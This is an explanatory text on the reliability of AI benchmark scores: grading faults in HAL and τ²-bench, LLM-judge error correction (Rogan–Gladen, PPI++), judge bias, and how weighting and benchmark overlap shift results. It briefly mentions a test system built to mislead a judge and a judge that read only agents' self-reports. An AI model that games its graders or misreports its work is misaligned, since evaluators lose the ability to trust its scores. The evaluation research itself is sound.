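
### An agent whose work went ungraded

Scoring code can also fail to apply a sound test. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed results from the published files of HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard, without running any agent. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control loop around a model). The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to the benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database,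 the Generalist trailed by 13 points, which would naturally suggest that a general-purpose agent is much worse at this specialised job.

The gap arose because τ-bench computes a mark only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent uses a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist runs its own loop, sends one closing message and exits. Unless it has transferred the customer along the way, the conversation usually doesn't formally end, because the simulated customer doesn't send the stop marker. The grader then never runs, and HAL stores a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes (single attempts at one task) but on only 51% of the Generalist's.

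Liu graded the remaining episodes by replaying each agent's recorded actions in the benchmark's own environment and applying the same rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, Tool-Calling's barely moved, and the 13-point gap closed to a tie. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model, with release date | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling, all graded |
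|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The better scaffold changed for only one of the nine models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the Generalist's figures is based on 40 to 82 episodes, too few to settle the closer comparisons. Across all 27 runs of the two scaffolds, complete grading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings, about one in seven.

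The corrected scores are more reliable for comparing the two scaffolds than for measuring how often either one succeeds. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require reading the database. τ-bench passes these episodes if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could also pass. This leniency applies to both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair, but the corrected score of 0.43 overstates how many customers got proper help. On tasks that require changing the database, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller gain came from 23 episodes in which the agent had made the required change but still received a zero.

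Liu found two more faults in HAL's files. The cost column counted some model calls twice, so one Claude Opus 4.1 run appears at $149.98 instead of $74.99. The recorded cost was exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and unaffected in 46, which distorts any comparison of value for money. The second fault is that the logs list the grader's actions as the agent's. These actions come from the reference solution, which the grader replays to work out the correct final database. They appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, yet the log shows the complete correct sequence.

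Reading logs is one of the best ways to find grading faults, provided the logs aren't contaminated. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read logs from τ-bench's airline tasks and concluded that task errors and ambiguities had understated agents' results by nearly 50% on a measure that requires an agent to solve a task in all five attempts. HAL's own log analysis had already found test items among the worked examples that a third scaffold gave the model, and HAL withdrew the scaffold for that reason in December 2025, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

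Liu reported the HAL faults on September 3, 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three, added notes to the leaderboard, and replied on October 7. The notes describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. HAL left the old numbers and files unchanged. By November 3, Liu had received no reply to the matching reports about τ-bench and τ²-bench. Liu also corrected the audit, because its first version used a rule that missed 73 Generalist episodes the grader had marked.

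### When the grader changes

A benchmark's maintainers sometimes repair its grader and run the new version on old recordings. Liu examined three such re-grades of τ²-bench. The maintainers announced the first, on banking tasks, and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. It only turned fails into passes, but some systems gained more than others, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The second changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, but the release notes did not include this warning. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older recordings, 77 marks changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

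The third re-grade, on telecom tasks, produced wrong scores because the re-grading program failed to recognise some recordings made in "solo" mode. In this mode, the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The program detects solo mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files carried a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed call to one of those tools failed. The program logged a warning each time but still printed a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which indicates that the name check caused the drops.

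Replacing the model used as an LLM judge also changes the grader. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built coding benchmarks at Meta from changes that its engineers had already merged. A judge scores an agent's code from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the merged version, and code above a set threshold passes. On two related benchmarks, of 105 and 150 tasks, the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both judges ranked the agents identically, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher. If the threshold is 75, code that GPT-5.5 scores at 70 fails, but it would pass if Claude scored it 11.5 points higher. The threshold therefore has to be set again whenever the judge changes.

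Swapping the judge gives good evidence that the level of the scores depends on the judge, but weaker evidence that their order doesn't, because those benchmarks compared settings of reasoning effort. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that a GPT-5.5 judge could favour GPT-5.5 in comparisons with other models.

A plausible ranking doesn't prove that a grader works, either. Shahidi and colleagues also tried a deliberately broken judge that read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code. Its average scores ranked the stronger model above the weaker one in all five pairs. But it passed between 90% and 96% of each model's answers, while the real judge passed between 64% and 73%.

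### Checks to run before trusting a score

The cheapest check is to report the graded fraction, the share of attempts that actually reached the grader. If a leaderboard stores ungraded attempts as failures, a published score *s* and a graded fraction *g* put the score under full grading between

*s* and *s* + (1 − *g*)

For the Generalist, that range is 0.30 to 0.79, which is too wide to support any claim about a 13-point gap. Leaving out the ungraded attempts would have given a score of 0.30/0.51, or about 0.59, well above the 0.43 that Liu found, because the ungraded attempts succeeded less often than the graded ones.

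Evaluators can also test the grader on answers whose correct marks they already know. A reference solution should pass and an empty answer should fail. *Veritas* (2026) ran this check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work. In the researchers' setup, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more. Some of those failures may come from the setup and not the benchmark, but an agent tested in that setup would also have scored zero for the same correct solutions. A harder check is to plant errors in the answers and see whether the grader catches them. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of work on office documents, planted 180 errors, and its grader caught 174.

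Evaluators should also report the exact version of the grader and the task data with every score. For an LLM judge, this includes the model, its instructions and the pass threshold. If the retailer's vendor updates the judge between March and June without announcing it, the assistant's score may rise even if the assistant hasn't improved. When the grader has to change, the evaluator should re-mark the old answers and publish the differences task by task. Liu also suggests that a re-grade should stop with an error once too many replayed actions fail, which would have caught the telecom fault.

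People then need to review the disputed items, including answers on which two graders disagree, answers whose marks change when they are graded again, and tasks that strong systems keep failing. At Meta, engineers reviewed 58 of the GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge had failed code for lacking details that the task never mentioned, much as the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified do.

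Rechecking only the disputed items biases the score, though. Suppose the retailer rereads the 20 answers that its grader failed and finds that five were fine. The assistant's score rises from 90% to 92.5%, and it could not have fallen, because nobody reread the 180 passes. When people checked 128 of the DocOps grader's decisions, they found three wrong passes as well as three wrong failures. The retailer should therefore also reread a random sample of the passes to estimate how many errors remain among the rest.

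## Correcting a score for known grader error

Once trusted people have checked a sample of a grader's marks, an evaluator knows roughly how often the grader passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones. The evaluator can use those two rates to estimate what the score would have been without the mistakes. The estimate doesn't show which marks are wrong, and it can't fix a score produced by code that never ran the grader. It also has a wider margin of error than the raw score, sometimes so wide that the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader and use only the trusted people's marks.

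### Working back from the raw score

Suppose an LLM judge marks 10,000 of the assistant's answers, far more than staff could read. Let θ be the true accuracy, meaning the share of answers that trusted humans would mark correct. Write *q*₁ for the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ for its specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *q*₀ of the incorrect ones, so the raw score *p* is on average

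*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones. The raw score is 60%, which the formula corrects to 50%. A raw score of 75% stays the same because the judge's two kinds of error cancel, and a raw score of 85% becomes about 92%. The raw score therefore overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. Raw scores from this judge range from 30% for a system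 that is always wrong to 90% for one that is always right. A retailer that needs 95% true accuracy should look for a raw score of 87%.

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. A score can't be corrected when *J* is 0, because the judge's marks contain no information about which answers are good. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that *J* is also the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences. If *J* is 0.6, two systems whose true scores are ten points apart appear six points apart.

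This makes *J* a better basis for choosing a judge than plain agreement with humans. If 95% of an assistant's answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time but has a *J* of zero. Collot and colleagues describe a real choice between two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 responses of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge agreed with the human labels 90% of the time and the second 85%. But the first caught only 57% of the violations and the second 76%, so the second had the higher *J*, 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which orders judges exactly as *J* does. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking systems in 75.2% of the simulated choices, compared with 67.5% when choosing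 by plain agreement.

### The margin of error

Nobody knows *q*₀ and *q*₁ exactly. The retailer has to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both the judge and trusted humans have marked. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

Var(θ) = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *n* is the number of test answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of truly incorrect and truly correct answers in the calibration set. Judging more test answers shrinks only the first term.

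For the raw 85%, with 100 calibration answers of each kind and an unlimited test, the numerator is

0.083² × 0.21/100 + 0.917² × 0.09/100 ≈ 0.00077

Dividing by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.00214, or a standard error of 4.6 points. The corrected score is therefore 92% give or take 9 points, however many answers the judge marks. With 10,000 answers, the ordinary interval around the raw score would be 85% give or take 0.7 points, which excludes the true accuracy. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, the 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's mistakes cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

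Nearly all the remaining uncertainty here comes from the judge's sensitivity, because most of the assistant's answers are correct. It therefore pays to put more correct answers into the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the shortest interval comes from choosing roughly

*m*₀ = (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)) × *m*₁

They suggest getting rough error rates from a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then using this rule to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. For the retailer's judge, the rule assigns 153 of 200 labels to correct answers and 47 to incorrect ones, which cuts the margin from 9 points to 7.5.

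Collecting incorrect answers can take a lot of staff time. If an assistant is right 92% of the time, staff would have to read about 1,250 of its answers to find 100 bad ones. Planting errors or borrowing answers from a weaker assistant takes less work, but the retailer then has to assume that the judge grades those errors as accurately as it grades the assistant's own.

If the retailer ignores the judge and has staff read 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin is only 3.8 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judging and the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, it doesn't help at any level of true accuracy. For a system with 95% true accuracy, the judge has to be right about 96% of the time on both good and bad answers.

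Judges are often less accurate than that. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, using comparisons that involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Newer judges may do better on both, but the difference between the benchmarks suggests that evaluators have to check a judge on the specific task they use it for.

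### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula wastes information in the human marks if they come from a random sample of the answers under test. Those marks are direct evidence of the system's accuracy, but the formula uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them both as direct evidence of accuracy and to measure the judge's error.

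Suppose the judge passes 85% of the 10,000 answers, and staff re-mark a random sample of 200. Staff pass 184 of them (92%), while the judge passed 172 (86%). The judge was 6 points too strict on this sample, so PPI adds 6 points to the raw score, which gives 91%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human marks and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw:

θ = (human score on the sample) + λ × (judge's score on everything − judge's score on the sample)

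The judge passed 86% of the sample but only 85% of all the answers, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The weight λ sets how much to adjust for that difference. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, which gives 91%, and at λ = 0 it is the human score alone, 92%. With unlimited judging, the estimate is most precise when λ = θ(1 − θ)*J* / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.36 for this judge. As a judge gets worse, this λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human score.

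*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong marks and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be with the same data. Maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy and judge error rates that make all the observed marks most probable, is equally precise. So is a simpler procedure, in which staff find what share of the answers the judge passed are correct (here 97%) and what share of the answers it failed are correct (here 61%). The retailer then averages the two, weighted by the shares of answers the judge passed and failed: 0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 61% ≈ 92%.

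Their variance formulas give these 95% margins of error, in points, for 200 random human marks and unlimited judging:

| Method | True accuracy 92%, judge 0.9 / 0.7 | True accuracy 50%, judge 0.9 / 0.7 | True accuracy 92%, judge 0.95 / 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ± 3.8 | ± 6.9 | ± 3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 7.3 | ± 8.9 | ± 3.4 |
| PPI | ± 4.6 | ± 6.0 | ± 3.0 |
| PPI++ | ± 3.4 | ± 5.5 | ± 2.5 |

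The two numbers for each judge are its sensitivity and specificity. In the first column, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse than using the human marks alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the human marks alone, making 200 of them as useful as about 255. With the better judge in the last column, PPI++ makes them as useful as about 460.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the strongest systems, since no better model exists to judge them.

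Rogan–Gladen intervals are especially wide compared with those from PPI++ when the judge is weak. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, Chen and colleagues found them about ten times as wide. They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes on a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons with each rival. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to show much about which model people preferred. For some combinations of judge and rival, intervals around the uncorrected score never contained the true win rate.

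With very few human labels, accepting a little bias can reduce the overall error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score by maximum likelihood, but restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range suggested by the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the range is wrong, the resulting bias doesn't go away as more data are collected. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from misestimating how often the judge marks good answers as failures.

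*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tries discarding the judge's marks wherever a classifier predicts that humans would disagree with them. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human preferences in only 68% of some 55,000 comparisons.

All this assumes that the evaluator chose in advance which answers humans would mark. Some leaderboards instead use earlier votes to pick the next pair of models to compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods don't cover that case and proposes one that does.

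### Labels from an older or weaker system

PPI++ is the better choice when the human labels come from the answers under test. Evaluators often want to reuse labels they already have, in which case Rogan–Gladen has an advantage.

Suppose the retailer's calibration set dates from March, when the assistant was right half the time and the judge passed 60% of its answers, 10 points too many. By June the assistant is right 92% of the time and the judge passes 85% of its answers. PPI still subtracts 10 points and gives 75%. The procedure that applies March's rates of correct answers among the judge's passes (75%) and fails (13%) gives 66%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 92%, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and these don't depend on the share of answers that are correct.

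Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They held the test accuracy at 50%, varied the accuracy of the calibration set from 25% to 75%, and kept the judge's error rates fixed. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. For the same reason, it can use a calibration set that deliberately overrepresents bad answers. Such a set would bias PPI's estimate unless the evaluator reweighted the answers.

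The condition is strict because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a judge's verdict may depend on an answer's length or style as well as its correctness. If June's answers are longer than March's and the judge is biased toward long answers, its specificity has probably dropped. In that case, they suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers.

The formula divides by *J*, which can turn a small mismatch in the judge's rates into a larger error. If the judge now passes 84% of the assistant's correct answers, down from 90% in March, the raw score falls to 79.5%, and correcting it with the old rates gives 82.5%. The true accuracy is still 92%, so a six-point drop in the judge's sensitivity has caused a 9.5-point error in the result. The retailer can detect the problem by having staff mark a fresh sample in June, but that sample would also supply the labels it needs for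 PPI++.

### What correction does to order and correlation

Whether correcting scores helps to predict field outcomes depends on whether the judge makes the same errors for every system. Suppose it does, and the retailer compares three assistants with the share of customer problems each settled in use. The figures are made up:

| | Raw score | Corrected score | Problems settled in use |
|---|---|---|---|
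| Assistant C | 60% | 50% | 48% |
| Assistant D | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Assistant E | 85% | 92% | 70% |

With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts the same number from every raw score and divides by the same *J*. This linear rescaling can't change the order of the scores or their correlation with the field outcome, which is 0.95 for both raw and corrected scores. If the retailer fitted a straight line to forecast the field outcome, it would get identical forecasts from either set of scores. These results hold even if its estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁ are wrong, provided that it uses the same estimates for all three assistants, that they add up to more than 1, and that every corrected score stays between 0% and 100%.

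The correction changes only the level of the scores, and it does not necessarily bring them closer to the field results. In the table, it brings assistant C's score to within two points of its field result but raises E's from 15 points too high to 22 points too high.

Correction can change the ranking of systems if the judge's error rates vary by system. Suppose one assistant has a raw score of 80%, and the judge marks its answers with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Its corrected score is 0.50/0.65, or 77%. A second assistant has a raw score of 78%, but the judge marks its answers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, so its corrected score is 0.58/0.70, or 83%. The order reverses because the judge accepted more of the first assistant's wrong answers (30% versus 20%) and rejected more of the second's correct ones (10% versus 5%). Correction can therefore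 raise or lower the correlation between scores and field outcomes.

The retailer has to calibrate the judge separately on each assistant to detect such a reversal, and this takes more labels than it may expect. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers for each assistant, the second assistant's six-point lead has a margin of error of about nine points. The retailer could conclude that the raw order is unreliable, but not that the opposite order is right.

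Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off by ranking six models on Chatbot Arena 100 times, each time using a different tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking, while corrected scores did so in 37% of trials. With Claude Haiku 4.5, correction raised the figure from 7% to 40%. Rescaling every model's score in the same way couldn't have changed the ranking, so these gains come from correcting the models differently. With GPT-4.1, however, correction lowered the figure from 86% to 46%, because the noise from the estimated error rates outweighed the bias removed. When the calibration set grew to 40% of the votes, correction improved GPT-4.1's figure from 61% to 75%.

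### Do judges make the same errors for every system?

The clearest evidence that they don't comes from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because MMLU-Pro has an answer key, Fiedler could compute the judges' true error rates for each model.

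In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, hardly better than guessing. Gemma was in truth 4.8 points more accurate, and the different methods gave these estimates of its lead:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
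| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's error rates for Gemma made a wrong result much worse, yet the result still appeared well supported. PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at three times the true size. In mathematics, the judges were more accurate and the difference in *J* between the two models was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to detect a difference in *J* is therefore a weak reason to share a calibration set, especially when the two systems have similar scores.

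PPI++ can't avoid this by sharing labels between models either. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can use one model's labels to estimate another model's accuracy without bias only if λ equals 1/*J*, which turns the formula into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Chen and colleagues also found that judge quality varied with the models being compared. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, *J* was 0.43 for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on fewer than 50 human votes, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

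Some of the variation arises because a judge can't catch a mistake that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers correct when it shared them, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers wrong when it had missed them. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for every model it marks.

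They also found judges that inflated the scores of models from their own provider. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same danger in medicine, where a GPT judge might overlook clinical errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognize. But the type of mistake may matter more than whether the judge and the model belong to the same family. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in clinical work by AI systems and measured how well judges told the faulty versions from the safe ones. Judges seemed to favor their own family, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of fault. Fiedler's biology result also runs counter to favoritism, because Gemma 4 was much harsher on Gemma 3 than on Qwen.

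If a judge's error rate depends mostly on the type of fault, it will differ between two systems that tend to fail in different ways. The retailer's judge might easily catch false delivery dates but miss promises of refunds that the shop doesn't owe. An assistant that mostly makes the second mistake would then score too high, whoever built it.

Rare faults also make a score harder to correct. In the clinical study, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be genuine if 1% of cases contained a fault, compared with 63% if 5% did. The raw failure rate of a very safe system therefore consists largely of false alarms, and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can be larger than the true failure rate.

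Fiedler recommends publishing each system's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals, and the difference in *J* between systems. When *J* is low or the difference is large, evaluators should weaken their claim rather than look for a formula that gives a more convenient answer.

### The human marks as the standard

Every method here estimates how the human markers would have marked all the answers. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human judgment as the truth and assume that markers agree or have a rule for settling disputes. If the retailer's staff work from an out-of-date refund policy, they will mark some wrong answers as correct, and the corrected score will reflect those mistakes. Even if they mark properly, the corrected score still counts an answer as a success when the customer misunderstood it or gave up before reaching the end.

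An evaluator can choose labels that are closer to real use. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrate cheap judge scores against a small sample of the outcome the evaluator cares about, such as expert judgment, user satisfaction or a business result. The retailer could label 200 past conversations by whether the customer had to write again within a week. On 4,961 chat prompts and five systems, with trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. It also checks each system's calibrated scores against a few trusted labels for that system. One system, which the researchers had designed to mislead the judge, failed this check. The method does not report an absolute score for a system that fails.

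These labels exist only for assistants that customers have already used. For an assistant that hasn't launched, the retailer can correct the judge's scores towards its staff's opinion, or use the relationship between judge scores and repeat messages from an earlier assistant, which may not hold for the new one.

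## Choosing weights and seeing how far they move the result

Once the marks are as accurate as an evaluator can make them, someone still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose the evaluator sorts the test cases into *k* groups and works out the system's accuracy *a* on each group. The score is then

*S* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where the weights *w* add up to 1. The retailer's groups were deliveries and refunds, but they could also be medical specialties, programming languages or whole benchmarks.

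### What the weights stand for

"Equal weights" can mean several things. If a developer combines a benchmark of 900 items with one of 100, the larger makes up 90% of the score when every item counts equally, but only half when every benchmark does. Many benchmarks also consist of several tasks, and counting every task equally would give another set of weights. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual training data, averages the benchmarks within each category and then averages the categories, so that a category with many benchmarks doesn't dominate.

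All these schemes depend on how many items, tasks or benchmarks people happened to write. Weighting each group by its share of deployment cases instead gives an estimate of the accuracy users would experience, provided the test cases in each group resemble the real ones.

An evaluator can also weight by severity. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for good replies to health questions and gave each criterion points based on its importance, with negative points for harmful content. Such a score doesn't show how often a system fails, because a reply that earns 70% of the points may have left out one vital instruction or several minor ones. To estimate the average harm from failures per case, an evaluator has to multiply each group's share of actual use by its failure rate and by the average harm of a failure in that group, then add the results.

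### The limit on movement

Let *m* be the share of the total weight that moves from some groups to others when the weights change. The score can then change by at most

*m* × (accuracy on the best group − accuracy on the worst group)

The change reaches this limit only if all the weight that moves goes from the least accurate group to the most accurate, or the reverse. When the retailer replaced its test's 60/40 split between deliveries and refunds with the real 30/70 split, 30% of the weight moved from deliveries to refunds. Assistant A had scored 100% on deliveries and 25% on refunds, so its score could change by at most 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 points, and it fell by that amount. Assistant B's two accuracies were only 25 points apart, so its score changed by 7.5 points. With two groups the change always equals the limit, and with more it is usually smaller.

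The same rule applies to one system's lead over another. A led B by 50 points on deliveries and trailed by 50 on refunds, a range of 100 points, so moving 30% of the weight changed its lead by 30 points, from +10 to −20. If one system leads in every group, it stays ahead under any weights. Reweighting can't make up for a group that the test leaves out, such as the retailer's warranty questions.

### A triage test in which half the cases are emergencies

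Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, tested whether 12 models could judge how urgently a patient needs care. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose among four levels in tests run in April 2026. The cases came from five existing collections, and 527 of them had one clearly correct level:

| Correct advice | Cases | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
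| Monitor at home | 77 | 15% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 110 | 21% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 78 | 15% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 262 | 50% |

The researchers then gave the four levels equal weight, which moved about a quarter of the total weight away from emergencies. Every model's accuracy fell, because the models were generally better at recognizing emergencies than mild cases. The order mostly held, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean identical rankings). No model moved more than three places, and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B last.

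Leaving out one collection at a time, which gives it a weight of zero, changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points. The largest change came from removing HealthBench, which had supplied 250 of the 527 cases, three quarters of them emergencies. Without those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 63% to about 49.5%. The limit on movement was 14.5 points, since 47% of the weight moved and the model's best and worst collections were 31 points apart. Leaving out a collection also changed some rankings. Without the posts from a Reddit medical forum, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth.

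Linzmayer and colleagues caution that the pooled score describes their own mixture of cases, not a population of users. Accuracy in a population of users could be very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% overall, but it got 99% of the emergencies right and only about 60% of the other cases. If one user in twenty had an emergency and the other cases kept the same relative proportions, its accuracy would be about 62%.

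Severity weights can change which model comes first. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended too much urgency in 7.7% of cases and too little in 7.1%, compared with 18.2% and 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both mistakes get the same weight, Claude is clearly better. If too little urgency gets more than about 2.3 times the weight of too much, Gemini is better on this mix of cases. A clinic and an overcrowded emergency department could reasonably choose different weights, but the accuracy score hides this choice.

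### What a heavy weight costs in precision

Giving a large weight to a small group makes the score depend on a few answers. If the groups contain *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on unrelated cases, the variance of the weighted score is

Var(*S*) = *w*₁²*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*a*₂(1 − *a*₂)/*n*₂ + …

Suppose the retailer has 180 test questions about deliveries and only 20 about refunds, and its assistant gets 90% of each kind right. With equal weight per question, the 95% margin of error is 4.2 points. If the questions are weighted to match the real mix of 30% deliveries and 70% refunds, the margin grows to 9.3 points, the same as for 40 equally weighted questions. A fresh sample of 60 delivery and 140 refund questions would reduce it to 4.2 points.

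The loss of precision is often smaller. If accuracy were the same in every group, giving AcuityBench's four levels equal weight would make the score from its 527 cases about as precise as an unweighted score from 413. Giving its five collections equal weight would make it about as precise as one from 219, because one collection has only 19 clear cases but would make up a fifth of the score.

### Benchmarks that count the same thing twice

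Composite scores average whole benchmarks, which may overlap. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face used from 2024 to rank openly available models. It averages six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Across 4,576 models, the rankings on these two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96. Together they make up a third of the composite score, so whatever they both measure counts twice.

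To estimate how much separate information a set of scores contains, Sha and Zhao use a measure called effective dimensionality. A standard technique, principal component analysis, divides the variation among models into independent directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each direction, then

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The measure is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if it is spread equally over six directions. It was 1.7 for the leaderboard. Its value depends on which models are compared. Its inventors recommend it for spotting redundancy, not for counting abilities.

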